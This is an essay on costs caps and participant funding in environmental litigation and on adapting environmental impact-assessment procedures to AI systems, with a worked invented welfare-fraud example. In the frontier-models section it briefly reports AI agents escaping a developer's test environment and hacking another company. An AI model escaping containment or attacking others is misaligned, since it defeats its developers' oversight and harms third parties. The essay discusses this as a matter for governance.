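The leading case began in 2003, when the Environment Agency let a cement works in Rugby, England, burn shredded tyres. Lilian Pallikaropoulos, who led the local campaign, was too well off for legal aid, so she asked for somebody who qualified to come forward. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Edwards and another) v Environment Agency* (2013), a judge inferred that David Edwards had sued so that the campaign could get public money. When he withdrew on the last day of his appeal, Pallikaropoulos took over. She lost that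 appeal and another in the House of Lords, then the highest court, which had refused to limit the costs she would owe if she lost. Two public bodies billed her a total of £88,100.

The British judges asked the CJEU how to decide whether that was too much. The CJEU (2013) replied that costs must not stop people from bringing or continuing a case, and that judges must count everything the claimant pays. The total must not exceed what she can afford, and must not be objectively unreasonable even if she can afford it. Judges can also consider her chances of success and the importance of the case. They cannot assume the cost was acceptable just because she continued the case.

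The ruling gave no method for calculating a reasonable sum. The public bodies reduced their claim against Pallikaropoulos to £25,000, which she had already deposited as security, and the UK Supreme Court ordered her to pay all of it.

By then England and Wales had fixed caps on costs in environmental cases. Under the Ministry of Justice's current rules, an individual who loses such a case against a public body pays at most £5,000 of the other side's costs, and an organisation pays at most £10,000. A public body that loses pays at most £35,000. Claimants must disclose their finances, including money from supporters, and a judge can raise, lower or remove a cap.

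The caps don't limit what a claimant pays her own lawyers. If she spends £60,000 on them and loses, the case costs her up to £65,000. If she wins, she recovers at most £35,000 and still pays at least £25,000 herself, unless the judge raises the defendant's cap. The problem is worse in Northern Ireland. Environment Links UK (2025), a coalition of environmental charities, says lawyers there cannot offer no-win, no-fee agreements and legal aid for these cases is scarce. Many people there have brought major environmental cases without a lawyer.

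Judges gained their current power to vary the caps in 2017. HSF Kramer's *Changes to environmental claims costs rules allowing judges to vary costs limits* (2017), a law firm's briefing, warned that claimants would no longer know in advance what losing might cost. The Aarhus Compliance Committee has since criticised judges for raising caps more often than lowering them, which it believes discourages people from suing. In one case a judge raised the conservation group WWF's cap from £10,000 to £35,000.

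The Committee wants the UK to let judges only lower a claimant's cap, which is already the rule in Northern Ireland. Environment Links UK says there is no evidence that this has led to more cases there, but it has an interest in the answer because its members use these rules. The UK government admits that its records of changes to the caps are incomplete. Judges do not always agree to raise a cap, and in October 2025 one refused to do so for two wildlife groups. Solicitors Journal reports that the government announced on the morning of the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties that it would not endorse the Committee's findings on costs.

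Claimants must also show that their case is environmental enough to qualify for a cap on costs. In 2023 the charity Foodrise challenged a trade deal with Australia because of its environmental impact. Foodrise (2026) says the High Court set a £10,000 cap on what it would have to pay if it lost, but the government appealed and won. According to Asquith, in *When is an environmental case not an Aarhus claim?*, the Court of Appeal limited the protection to direct breaches of environmental law, so incidental effects on the environment don't qualify. The charity has spent three years on this dispute over costs, and its original claim is on hold until the Supreme Court decides its further appeal, heard in June 2026 (UK Supreme Court, 2025).

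A cap for AI cases could cause similar disputes. A claimant might argue that a council ignored evidence about its housing software, relying on the general duty of public bodies to consider relevant facts. The government could reply that the cap does not apply because this duty is not AI law. People who challenge an AI system in England get no automatic cap unless the case is also environmental. A judge can limit costs in a public-interest case, but only after giving it permission to proceed, so the claimant has to start the case without knowing how much she might owe.

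### Money for advice and for taking part

A cap does not help someone understand a 475-page study. In 1986, the US Congress created Technical Assistance Grants for people living near the country's worst toxic waste sites, which the EPA cleans up, or makes polluters clean up, under the Superfund programme. A local group can receive up to $50,000 at first, and sometimes more later, to hire an independent adviser who explains the EPA's documents and helps the group comment on them.

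The group cannot spend the money on lawsuits or on new soil and water tests. If an adviser tells residents that the EPA took too few samples, the grant won't pay for more. The group must normally contribute a fifth of the project's cost, or $12,500 alongside a $50,000 grant, though it can count volunteers' time. It must also form a nonprofit corporation and keep accounts, which is hard for neighbours who have just learned that their wells may be contaminated. The EPA has made only a few hundred of these grants, although about 1,800 sites have been on its priority list at some time. Most of the evidence about their effect comes from individual success stories, so it is hard to say how often an adviser changed a cleanup.

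Canada pays people to take part before a project goes ahead. The best-known example is Judge Thomas Berger's 1970s inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley in the Arctic. About C$1.8 million, a third of the inquiry's cost, went to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern towns and small businesses. Applicants had to show a clear interest in the project, a need for money and a plan for spending it. Berger recommended a ten-year delay in the valley and no pipeline across the northern Yukon. The funded groups helped produce much of the evidence he heard, though nobody can know what he would have recommended without it.

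Canadian law now requires the federal Impact Assessment Agency to run a participant funding programme. In 2017 an expert panel reviewing the system recommended that funding match the real cost of taking part, including in monitoring after approval, which suggests that funding had fallen short of that cost.

In the United States, the Clean Water Act and similar laws also let judges order the loser to pay the winner's lawyers. NEPA has no such clause, so plaintiffs rely on the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980, which makes the federal government pay unless its position was "substantially justified". Since 3 December 2026, a remand has been the only remedy for a NEPA violation, so agencies may now argue that plaintiffs who obtain one have not really won. That argument may fail, because the Supreme Court has treated some remands in benefits cases as victories.

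Fee recovery works only if a lawyer is willing to wait years and risk going unpaid, and it pays nothing to people who comment but never sue. Governments can also reduce the amount recovered. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups take challenge to legal costs caps in successful cases* (2026) reports that two Irish groups are contesting new limits on what winning claimants can recover, which they say break Irish and EU law.

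### What it takes to check an AI system

Suppose a tenants' group wants to know whether its council's assessment of housing software is any good. It would need four things:

| What the group needs | What it could find out | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates for each group of applicants | Whether the software wrongly ranks disabled applicants low more often than others | Provider, sometimes the council |
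| The test data, or a good description of it | Whether the provider tested the software on people like the council's applicants | Provider |
| Access to the system | Whether changing one detail, such as an address, changes the ranking | Council and provider |
| An expert | Whether the results support the assessment's conclusions | The group must find and pay one |

An expert can sometimes assess a system without access to it. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used Florida's public records law to obtain software-generated risk scores for more than 7,000 people who had been arrested, and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. Among those not charged, the software had wrongly rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The supplier preferred a different measure of fairness, by which its scores treated both groups alike.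 There was a similar disagreement over Smart Check in Amsterdam. ProPublica's method needs a record of what happened to people afterwards, which an employer does not have for the applicants it rejected.

A case in Idaho shows why the group needs an expert as well as the documents. The state cut Medicaid-funded help for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first treated the formula behind the cuts as a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued and got the formula and the data behind it. Statisticians found that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. The families could not have discovered this from their own letters. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method violated due process.

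### Who supplies the expertise

The ACLU runs largely on donations. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which challenged the home care algorithm, depends heavily on federal money. The law bars organisations that take that money from bringing class actions, so Legal Aid can represent individual clients but cannot sue on behalf of everyone whose hours an algorithm cut. Private lawyers take discrimination cases like the one against Workday in the hope of recovering fees. This suits cases with thousands of claimants and large sums at stake better than a dispute in one housing office.

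Journalists and academics have done much of the other investigative work. Foundations fund Lighthouse Reports, whose work on Smart Check depended on Amsterdam's cooperation. Students did the searching for the first study of New York's hiring audits. But these investigators choose their own subjects, so a tenants' group cannot tell them what to investigate. Regulators and public laboratories can demand more access, but they also set their own priorities. When the National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition after the *Bridges* case, it worked for the police forces that used the software.

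Organisations can also refuse to cooperate. Sweden's social insurance agency would not give Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* the data they needed to test its fraud model. The journalists could test it only because another public body, which inspects the agency, held data on some of the people the model had selected. They found that the model wrongly flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds more often than others.

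In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, stopped a study of how Instagram chose which posts to show people. About 1,500 volunteers had installed a browser tool that recorded what they saw. Facebook, which owns Instagram, said the tool broke its terms, and AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a lawsuit with such a rich company. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. EU law has since given approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act gives outside researchers no similar right to data about welfare or hiring software.

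Few auditors publish their prices. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 to review Smart Check and cooperated fully. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that checking one high-risk system's compliance with the planned AI Act would cost €3,000 to €7,500, but that would not cover an investigation on behalf of the people the system affects. An expert who has to fight for data will cost more, mostly in lawyers' time. Houston's school district paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs, which is a rough guide to the extra cost, though it covered a whole lawsuit.

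Those figures suggest that a grant the size of Superfund's could pay for a competent review of one AI system, if the law also required the provider to give the reviewer access to its records. If 300 councils used the same product and split the cost of one €35,000 review, each would pay about €117.

### Organised groups and slow projects

Some object that such help goes mostly to organisations that know how to apply for it, and there is some support for this. Environmental Standards Scotland (2024) cites figures from October 2021 showing that 60% of public complaints to the Aarhus Compliance Committee came from nongovernmental organisations and only 22.6% from individuals, although complaining is free. So removing fees does not by itself bring in people who lack time, confidence or advice.

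Organised interests take part even without financial help. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found in 2011 that trade associations and private companies had brought nearly half of the lawsuits against the EPA over the previous 16 years, compared with 30% for environmental and citizens' groups. The Treasury paid about $1.8 million a year to plaintiffs who won environmental cases against the agency between 2003 and 2010, a small sum for a national government. Ending these payments would mainly hurt the plaintiffs with the smallest budgets.

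The rules can also direct help to people who need it. Superfund grants exclude companies that may be responsible for the pollution and groups affiliated with national organisations. England's £5,000 cap is available to individuals. Francis Taylor Building's *Aarhus Costs Protection in Agricultural Subsidy Judicial Reviews* describes a High Court ruling that a farmer's claim about subsidies qualified for costs protection.

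The more serious objection is that cheap lawsuits delay useful projects. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation argued that low caps encourage hopeless claims. It found that two nuclear projects had faced seven judicial reviews, of which six had failed and one was pending (Solicitor News, *Judicial reviews delaying UK nuclear projects, PM taskforce warns*). *The real problem with JR* (Dumitriu, 2026) cites an official estimate that a legal delay to a major road scheme costs taxpayers £60 million to £120 million, far more than a losing claimant's £10,000. The cost is so high largely because idle workers must still be paid and materials become more expensive.

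Developers can lose money even when a claim fails quickly. Local Government Lawyer's *Aarhus cost cap applies at all stages of environmental claims* describes a case in which the countryside charity CPRE owed £8,124.50 to a council and a minister. The developer, Roxhill, could not recover all its costs because CPRE's liability was capped at £10,000.

The taskforce's count does not show that the caps caused the lawsuits, because it includes no estimate of how many people would have sued without them. Higher costs would discourage poor claimants with good cases but not rich claimants with bad ones. A reform has given judges new powers to dismiss weak claims early, and it did not change what claimants pay. Dumitriu, who wants tighter limits on lawsuits, reports that a judge used these powers to end a challenge to a solar farm in Kent, and he expects the farm to open about a year sooner as a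 result.

The UK government still plans to change the caps. In March 2026 it said it would ask the committee that writes court rules to amend them by the end of 2027, but it has not chosen the new amounts. EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026) lists the taskforce's proposals, which include raising the caps with inflation, doubling them at each stage of a case, and setting a crowdfunded claimant's cap at 70% of the money raised. Doubling would take an individual's £5,000 cap to £20,000 by the third stage, before inflation. Under the 70% cap, a group that raised £40,000 from its neighbours could owe the other side £28,000, leaving £12,000 that it could safely spend on its own lawyers.

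Paying for advice before an authority decides is less likely to cause delay, because a grant does not itself halt a decision. An expert could review an AI system while the authority compares suppliers, and might find a fault while it is still cheap to fix. Someone other than the authority or the supplier would have to choose the expert for the review to be independent. From 1989 to 1996, Ontario had a workable arrangement for hearings on large energy and environmental projects, in which an independent panel decided which public-interest groups needed money and the developer had to pay.

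## An environmental-style procedure applied to an AI system

Paying an expert to review an assessment achieves little unless the assessment is done while someone can still change the decision. Environmental law does this by tying the assessment to a permit. Most AI systems need no permit, and a legislator copying the procedure would also have to deal with other differences between AI systems and projects such as dams and motorways.

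### Where the comparison strains

NEPA reaches private projects only through federal permits and funding. A pipeline company cannot start digging until an agency approves, so opponents know whom to write to and sue. Metcalf and colleagues point out that opponents sue the agency that accepted the assessment, and that they would need to show a more direct harm to sue the company. A firm usually needs no one's approval to start ranking job applicants with software.

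Developers may also make the important choices long before any step that looks like a decision. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes a study of a firm that found potential customers for car dealers. Its data scientists wanted to keep more dealers as clients. They decided that this meant offering better leads, and then that a better lead was a person who could get a loan. Their data gave credit scores only in broad bands, so they ended up predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The firm arrived at this prediction through small practical steps, none of which would have seemed like the time to apply for a permit.

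A law can create the missing moment by defining what triggers an assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls this trigger the "catalyzing event". Lawmakers can choose one at any stage of a system's life, and harm too large to ignore may also be one. Selbst looks for "pause points", natural breaks in a team's work, because research in several industries found that people use checklists far more when stopping is easy. But a break that suits the developers may come after they have settled what the system predicts, and a trigger based on harm comes later still. The law would therefore need at least one early trigger that applies even when stopping is inconvenient.

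Systems also change after release, while an impact statement describes a project at one date. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, criticize model cards, the short documents in which developers report how a model performed in tests, for the same reason. They prefer "Reward Reports", in which developers write down what a system is for and how they would notice it failing, and then log every change. They concede that these reports do not track performance over time, so they suggest adding regular scores on standard tests and a way to collect users' complaints. Their proposal is only a sketch, and it relies on feedback from users. A welfare claimant never uses the welfare office's software, so she would have no way to submit a complaint through it.

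Public comment is harder to apply to private companies than to government departments. Selbst expects the public to tolerate slow procedures more readily in government than in business. He also expects firms to plead trade secrecy and to write vaguer documents the more they have to publish. He is therefore open to a system in which companies show their full assessments to a regulator, which then publishes what it has learned. He acknowledges, however, that a regulator working in private can more easily come to see things as the industry does.

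Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, collect ways to put pressure on companies without holding a public hearing for every product. A November 2024 draft of California's privacy rules would have made companies explain why they had consulted nobody outside. A 2022 federal bill would have made them record which recommendations they rejected, and why. A stronger law would let affected groups veto a system. The closest existing precedents apply only to public bodies. Washington State and Colorado require state agencies that want to use facial recognition to publish a report, take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. For companies, a duty to explain is politically easier to pass than a veto, but a company could give the same explanation every time.

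Affected people are also scattered, so someone has to find them or speak for them. Kaminski and Malgieri would begin with existing bodies such as trade unions, consumer associations and disability groups. They also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe to choose community members much as courts choose juries. Kaminski and Malgieri found that hardly any laws define what it means to represent a group, which leaves the choice to the company or the agency. They warn against hearing only a group's most privileged members. Affected people also need information and expertise, and Kaminski, in *Voices In, Voices Out*, concludes that none of the laws she reviewed does enough to provide them.

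Kaminski and Malgieri would also let scattered people who have never met act together after a system is in use. If enough of them contested its decisions, the regulator would have to order a new assessment, and a very high number could lead to a recall. But this works only if people know that a system scored them, and Kaminski and Malgieri warn that a lack of challenges does not show that a system is sound.

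The last difference is that developers often cannot measure an AI system's harm until people use it. Engineers can estimate how much land a dam will flood before construction starts, but an AI system's error rate depends on whom it scores and what staff do with the result. Selbst gives the example of Duke University's hospital, where a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised so many alarms that staff grew tired of them. The team behind the next tool sent its alerts to a nurse, who decided which ones to pass on.

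A trial on past cases, followed by monitoring, closes much of this gap. But Metcalf and colleagues explain that measuring an impact means comparing the world with the project to the world without it, and an office can no longer make that comparison once the software replaces the old method. To preserve the comparison, the office would have to keep choosing some cases the old way or at random, and would investigate some innocent people only to measure the software's impact.

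### An invented case

In this invented example, a city pays benefits to 40,000 people a year and wants software to choose whom to investigate. The law requires the city to follow roughly the steps of the 1978 NEPA rules, and a court can suspend the system if the city skipped a step or carried one out badly. The city must also reopen the assessment if the error rates get worse.

The city begins by sending a notice to every claimant before it signs a contract. It has their addresses because it pays them. The notice describes the software and lists what the assessment will cover. Claimants can contest the list and ask why the city needs the software at all. One asks the city to study the cheaper option of asking people by letter to correct any mistakes before an investigator gets involved. Another says that the list includes privacy and cost but not how a family would pay rent if payments stopped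 during an investigation.

For the draft assessment, the city runs the software on last year's claims, and investigators recheck the files it flags, with no consequences for the claimants. The software flags 900 of the 30,000 people in group A (3%) and 1,100 of the 10,000 in group B, a minority (11%). Investigators find an irregularity in 600 of these 2,000 files, so in a year of live use the city would investigate about 1,400 people wrongly. Claimants can contest the draft's methods and what it leaves out. For example, it does not show how many of the 600 irregularities were in each group, or compare the software with the caseworkers who choose the cases now.

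The public has 45 days to comment. A claimants' association asks for the missing division. A cleaner from group B writes that her hours and those of many of her neighbours change every week, and asks whether the software treats a changing income as a warning sign. She knows nothing about software, but her comment is substantive because the city can test whether this happens. Two hundred people write only that they oppose the plan, and the city does not have to answer them in detail.

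The city must then publish a reasoned response. It gives the association the figures it asked for:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Real irregularity | 270 | 330 | 600 |
| Investigated wrongly | 630 | 770 | 1,400 |
| Wrongly investigated, as a share of all claimants | 2.1% | 7.7% | 3.5% |

The city argues that the software is fair because 30% of its flags are right in each group. The association replies that a claimant in group B is nearly four times as likely to go through a needless investigation. Both statements are true, and claimants can now argue in public about which measure of fairness should count. Amsterdam's officials settled a similar question among themselves. The city's answer to the cleaner is much worse, because it says only that the supplier has tested the software for accuracy.

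The city then decides to buy the software and publishes its reasons. Claimants can contest whether those reasons follow from the evidence, but under the procedure the city may still accept 1,400 wrong investigations a year if it has properly considered them.

The association asks a court to review the decision. Metcalf and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that people use against environmental assessments, and the association can make all three. It can argue that the assessment left out an important effect, the unpaid rent; that the city used inadequate methods, because it never tested the cleaner's point; and that the city should have chosen the letter instead. The argument about methods is the most promising, because the city had a precise question in writing and did not answer it. A judge would be more reluctant to tell a city which option to choose.

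The judge suspends the software and sends the assessment back. When the city finally runs the test, it finds that ignoring changes in income would remove 300 flags, all in group B. Thirty of those people had a real irregularity, so the change would spare 270 people a needless investigation each year but miss 30 irregularities. The city accepts the change. The forecast number of wrong investigations falls to 1,130, and the forecast share of group B claimants wrongly investigated falls from 7.7% to 5%.

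The city must also publish its error rates every three months and reopen the assessment if any group's rate rises more than a fifth above the forecast. For group B, the forecast is 5% and the limit is 6%. A year later, after the city redesigns its claim form, it wrongly investigates 170 of the 2,500 group B claimants it scores in three months, or 6.8%. If the underlying rate were still 5%, chance would push the published rate over the limit in only about one period in a hundred. The city has to find the cause and invite comments again, and claimants can contest its explanation or the way it counted.

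The same rule would work badly in a town a tenth of the size. With 250 group B claimants in each period, chance alone would push the rate over the limit in nearly one period in five. Small towns would have to combine their figures over a longer time, or with those of other towns that use the same software, and a real fault would take longer to show.

### Changing one rule at a time

Suppose first that the city has no duty to respond to comments. It could file the cleaner's letter without answering it and go ahead, leaving the association no inadequate response to show a judge. The association would instead have to prove that changes in income affected the scores, which only the city and the supplier can test. The city would therefore go on wrongly investigating 270 people a year.

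Suppose that duty is restored, but people can sue only over issues they raised in their own comments, as BAAJA now requires for NEPA reviews with a comment period. If a fifth of next year's claimants are new, 8,000 of the people the software scores will have had no reason to comment when the city asked. If the cleaner cannot afford a lawyer and the association asked only for the division between the groups, nobody can take the point about income to court, even though the city received it in writing.

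The city has a fair interest in hearing objections before it decides, and a rule that somebody must have raised the issue beforehand would protect that interest. Requiring the plaintiff to be that person gives the city no earlier warning and only reduces the number of people who can sue. Neither rule makes sense for the later rise in errors, because nobody could have commented on it before it happened.

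Finally, suppose anyone affected can sue, but the judge can only send the assessment back for correction while the software stays in use. If the correction takes six months, the city will wrongly investigate about 700 more people, 385 of them in group B. The city also has little reason to hurry, because it can keep using the software.

The benefit of suspending the software depends on what replaces it. If caseworkers went back to choosing cases and wrongly investigated 500 people in those six months, a suspension would spare 200 people. If they wrongly investigated 900, the suspension would do more harm than good. The judge therefore needs the comparison with caseworkers that the draft left out, and more than one remedy to choose from. She might let the city keep using the software, provided the software ignores changes in income until the city finishes the study. Idle contractors on a half-built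 tunnel cost money every day, but a city can usually turn software off and on again cheaply, so the argument for letting a faulty project continue is weaker here than for construction.

### Frontier models

The scholars who designed these procedures mostly had hiring tools, loan decisions and medical software in mind. In 2021 Selbst set aside the threat from a future superintelligence because he saw it as not a near-term concern and essentially unrelated to the machine learning of the time. Since then, AI agents have escaped from a developer's test environment and hacked another company. Whether the procedure could cover the most capable models is now a practical question, and little has been written about it.

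The start of a large training run is the closest equivalent to breaking ground on a dam, because it is expensive and planned in advance. But nobody yet knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so an assessment at that stage can cover only the developer's plans, such as which tests it will run and which results would make it stop. The developer can assess the model itself once training ends. Waiting until public release would be too late, since the escaped agents were still in testing when they got out. A sensible law would therefore require a short assessment before training and a full one before anyone, including the developer's own staff, uses the model outside a sealed test environment. A serious incident would reopen the full assessment.

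The amount of computing used to train a model is an obvious way to decide whether the law covers it, and the EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a set amount. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the threshold would need regular revision or a second test based on what models can do.

Deciding who should speak for everyone is harder. In the invented city, the association knows its members and the cleaner knows something the engineers do not, but nobody has comparable first-hand knowledge of a catastrophe that has not happened. The public can still judge how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. An independent body could draw a panel by lot, much as in Okidegbe's proposal, to give that judgement without claiming to represent a particular group. The panel would need its own experts with access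 to the test results, or it would hear only the developer's account. Even a well-run panel would speak for only one country, although the risk would cross borders.

Companies could publish a good deal without helping anyone misuse a model. They could list the dangers they tested for, the limits they set beforehand, whether the model stayed within them, which safeguards they added, and any disagreement among the reviewers. They should not publish the questions and answers from a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or the methods that got past its safeguards. In environmental law, the 1978 NEPA rules dealt with a similar problem by letting an agency put classified material in a separate annex and publish the rest.

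Companies might move everything embarrassing into the annex, so an official outside the company should decide what goes there, and the panel's experts should be able to read it. Kaminski and Malgieri warn that affected people lose influence when only experts bound to secrecy can see documents. This arrangement would reduce that problem but not remove it.

A 45-day comment period for every model would also be hard to sustain when developers release new ones every few months. Kaminski and Malgieri want affected groups to have more say in general policy, partly so that they do not have to take part in every assessment. Under a similar approach, the public could comment once a year on each developer's testing plan, and an independent reviewer would check each new model against that plan. Commenters could still object that the plan omits a danger or sets too lax a limit.

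The procedure would have little effect unless somebody could stop a model from going into use. The remand-only rule would work worst for models that the public can download. A city can turn off its software after a judge finds a fault, but a developer cannot get back copies that people have already downloaded, so any review of such a release would have to finish beforehand.

### The case against copying the procedure

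People who object to the delay can point out that it also harms patients. Selbst imagines software that reduces the share of cancers that doctors miss from 20% to 15%. He uses the example to make a point about liability, but it also shows how much harm a slow procedure could do. For every 1,000 patients with that cancer examined during a delay, doctors would miss 50 cases that they would have caught with the software. Those patients will never learn that a comment period affected them, so they will not object to it.

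The procedure may also produce paperwork without careful thought. Mehta and colleagues report that agencies came to use impact statements to justify projects they had already chosen, and that the Army Corps of Engineers received about 59,000 comments on a single project in 2020. They see some of the same faults in AI assessments, and suggest that Canada's questionnaire may work mainly as a rubber stamp. In China, companies must file descriptions of certain algorithms with the authorities. Researchers who examined the social media company Weibo's disclosure about its list of popular searches concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the company disclosed. AI can now also write thousands of different letters for a campaign, as well as the official replies.

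Organised groups may gain the most from this procedure. Kaminski and Malgieri, who want stronger participation, accept that in the worst case it could let well-funded groups capture policy at the expense of more vulnerable ones. In the invented city, the supplier's rivals would have the motive and the money to write the most expert comments. There is little evidence of benefits to offset these drawbacks. Watkins and colleagues, who also see promise in the approach, wrote in 2021 that there was little empirical evidence that algorithmic assessments would be effective, or even desirable.

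The objection about delay is strongest when a system is clearly better than what it replaces. But an authority has to test a system to know that, and the public can comment during the test. In the invented city, the test on last year's claims and the 45 days for comment might add two or three months to a purchase that already takes a year. The law could also let an authority start using a system early, on a small scale, if it can show that waiting would put lives at risk.

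Selbst answers the complaint about paperwork by arguing that policymakers can use the information whatever the firms' motives. Regulators can learn which design choices cause which problems even if some firms are not candid. This depends on the documents being informative, and a regulator would have learned nothing from Weibo's description. The argument is stronger when the law requires figures, such as the number of people in each group whom the software wrongly flagged, because an empty answer is then easy to spot.

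Capture can also happen when the public is left out, because the company and the regulator would still meet. Metcalf and colleagues argue that without a third party, the regulator's goals drift towards the company's. In the early 1990s, the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed including public interest groups in regulation for this reason. A duty to answer arguments also gives large or wealthy groups less advantage than a vote or a private meeting would. The city had to apply the same standard to comments from a rival supplier's expert and from the cleaner, although the expert would have found it easier to meet.

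The procedure is hardest to justify for private products that make minor decisions and change every few weeks. A shop that uses AI to choose which discount to email does not need a comment period. The procedure makes the most sense where the system can do serious harm, the people it scores cannot go elsewhere, and the authority would otherwise decide alone. Benefits, policing, housing and migration fit that description.

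Another objection is political. Selbst notes that "reformers may get only one bite at the apple", so a law about assessments could use up the chance to pass one that restricts what AI systems may do. He answers that without assessments, lawmakers would lack some of the information they need, though he accepts that some technologies, such as facial recognition, may call for tougher rules at once. Legislators could reduce the risk by putting a limit in the same law. If the law had barred any system that wrongly investigates more than 5% of a group's claimants in a year, the invented city could not have bought the software as first proposed, however well it explained its reasons.
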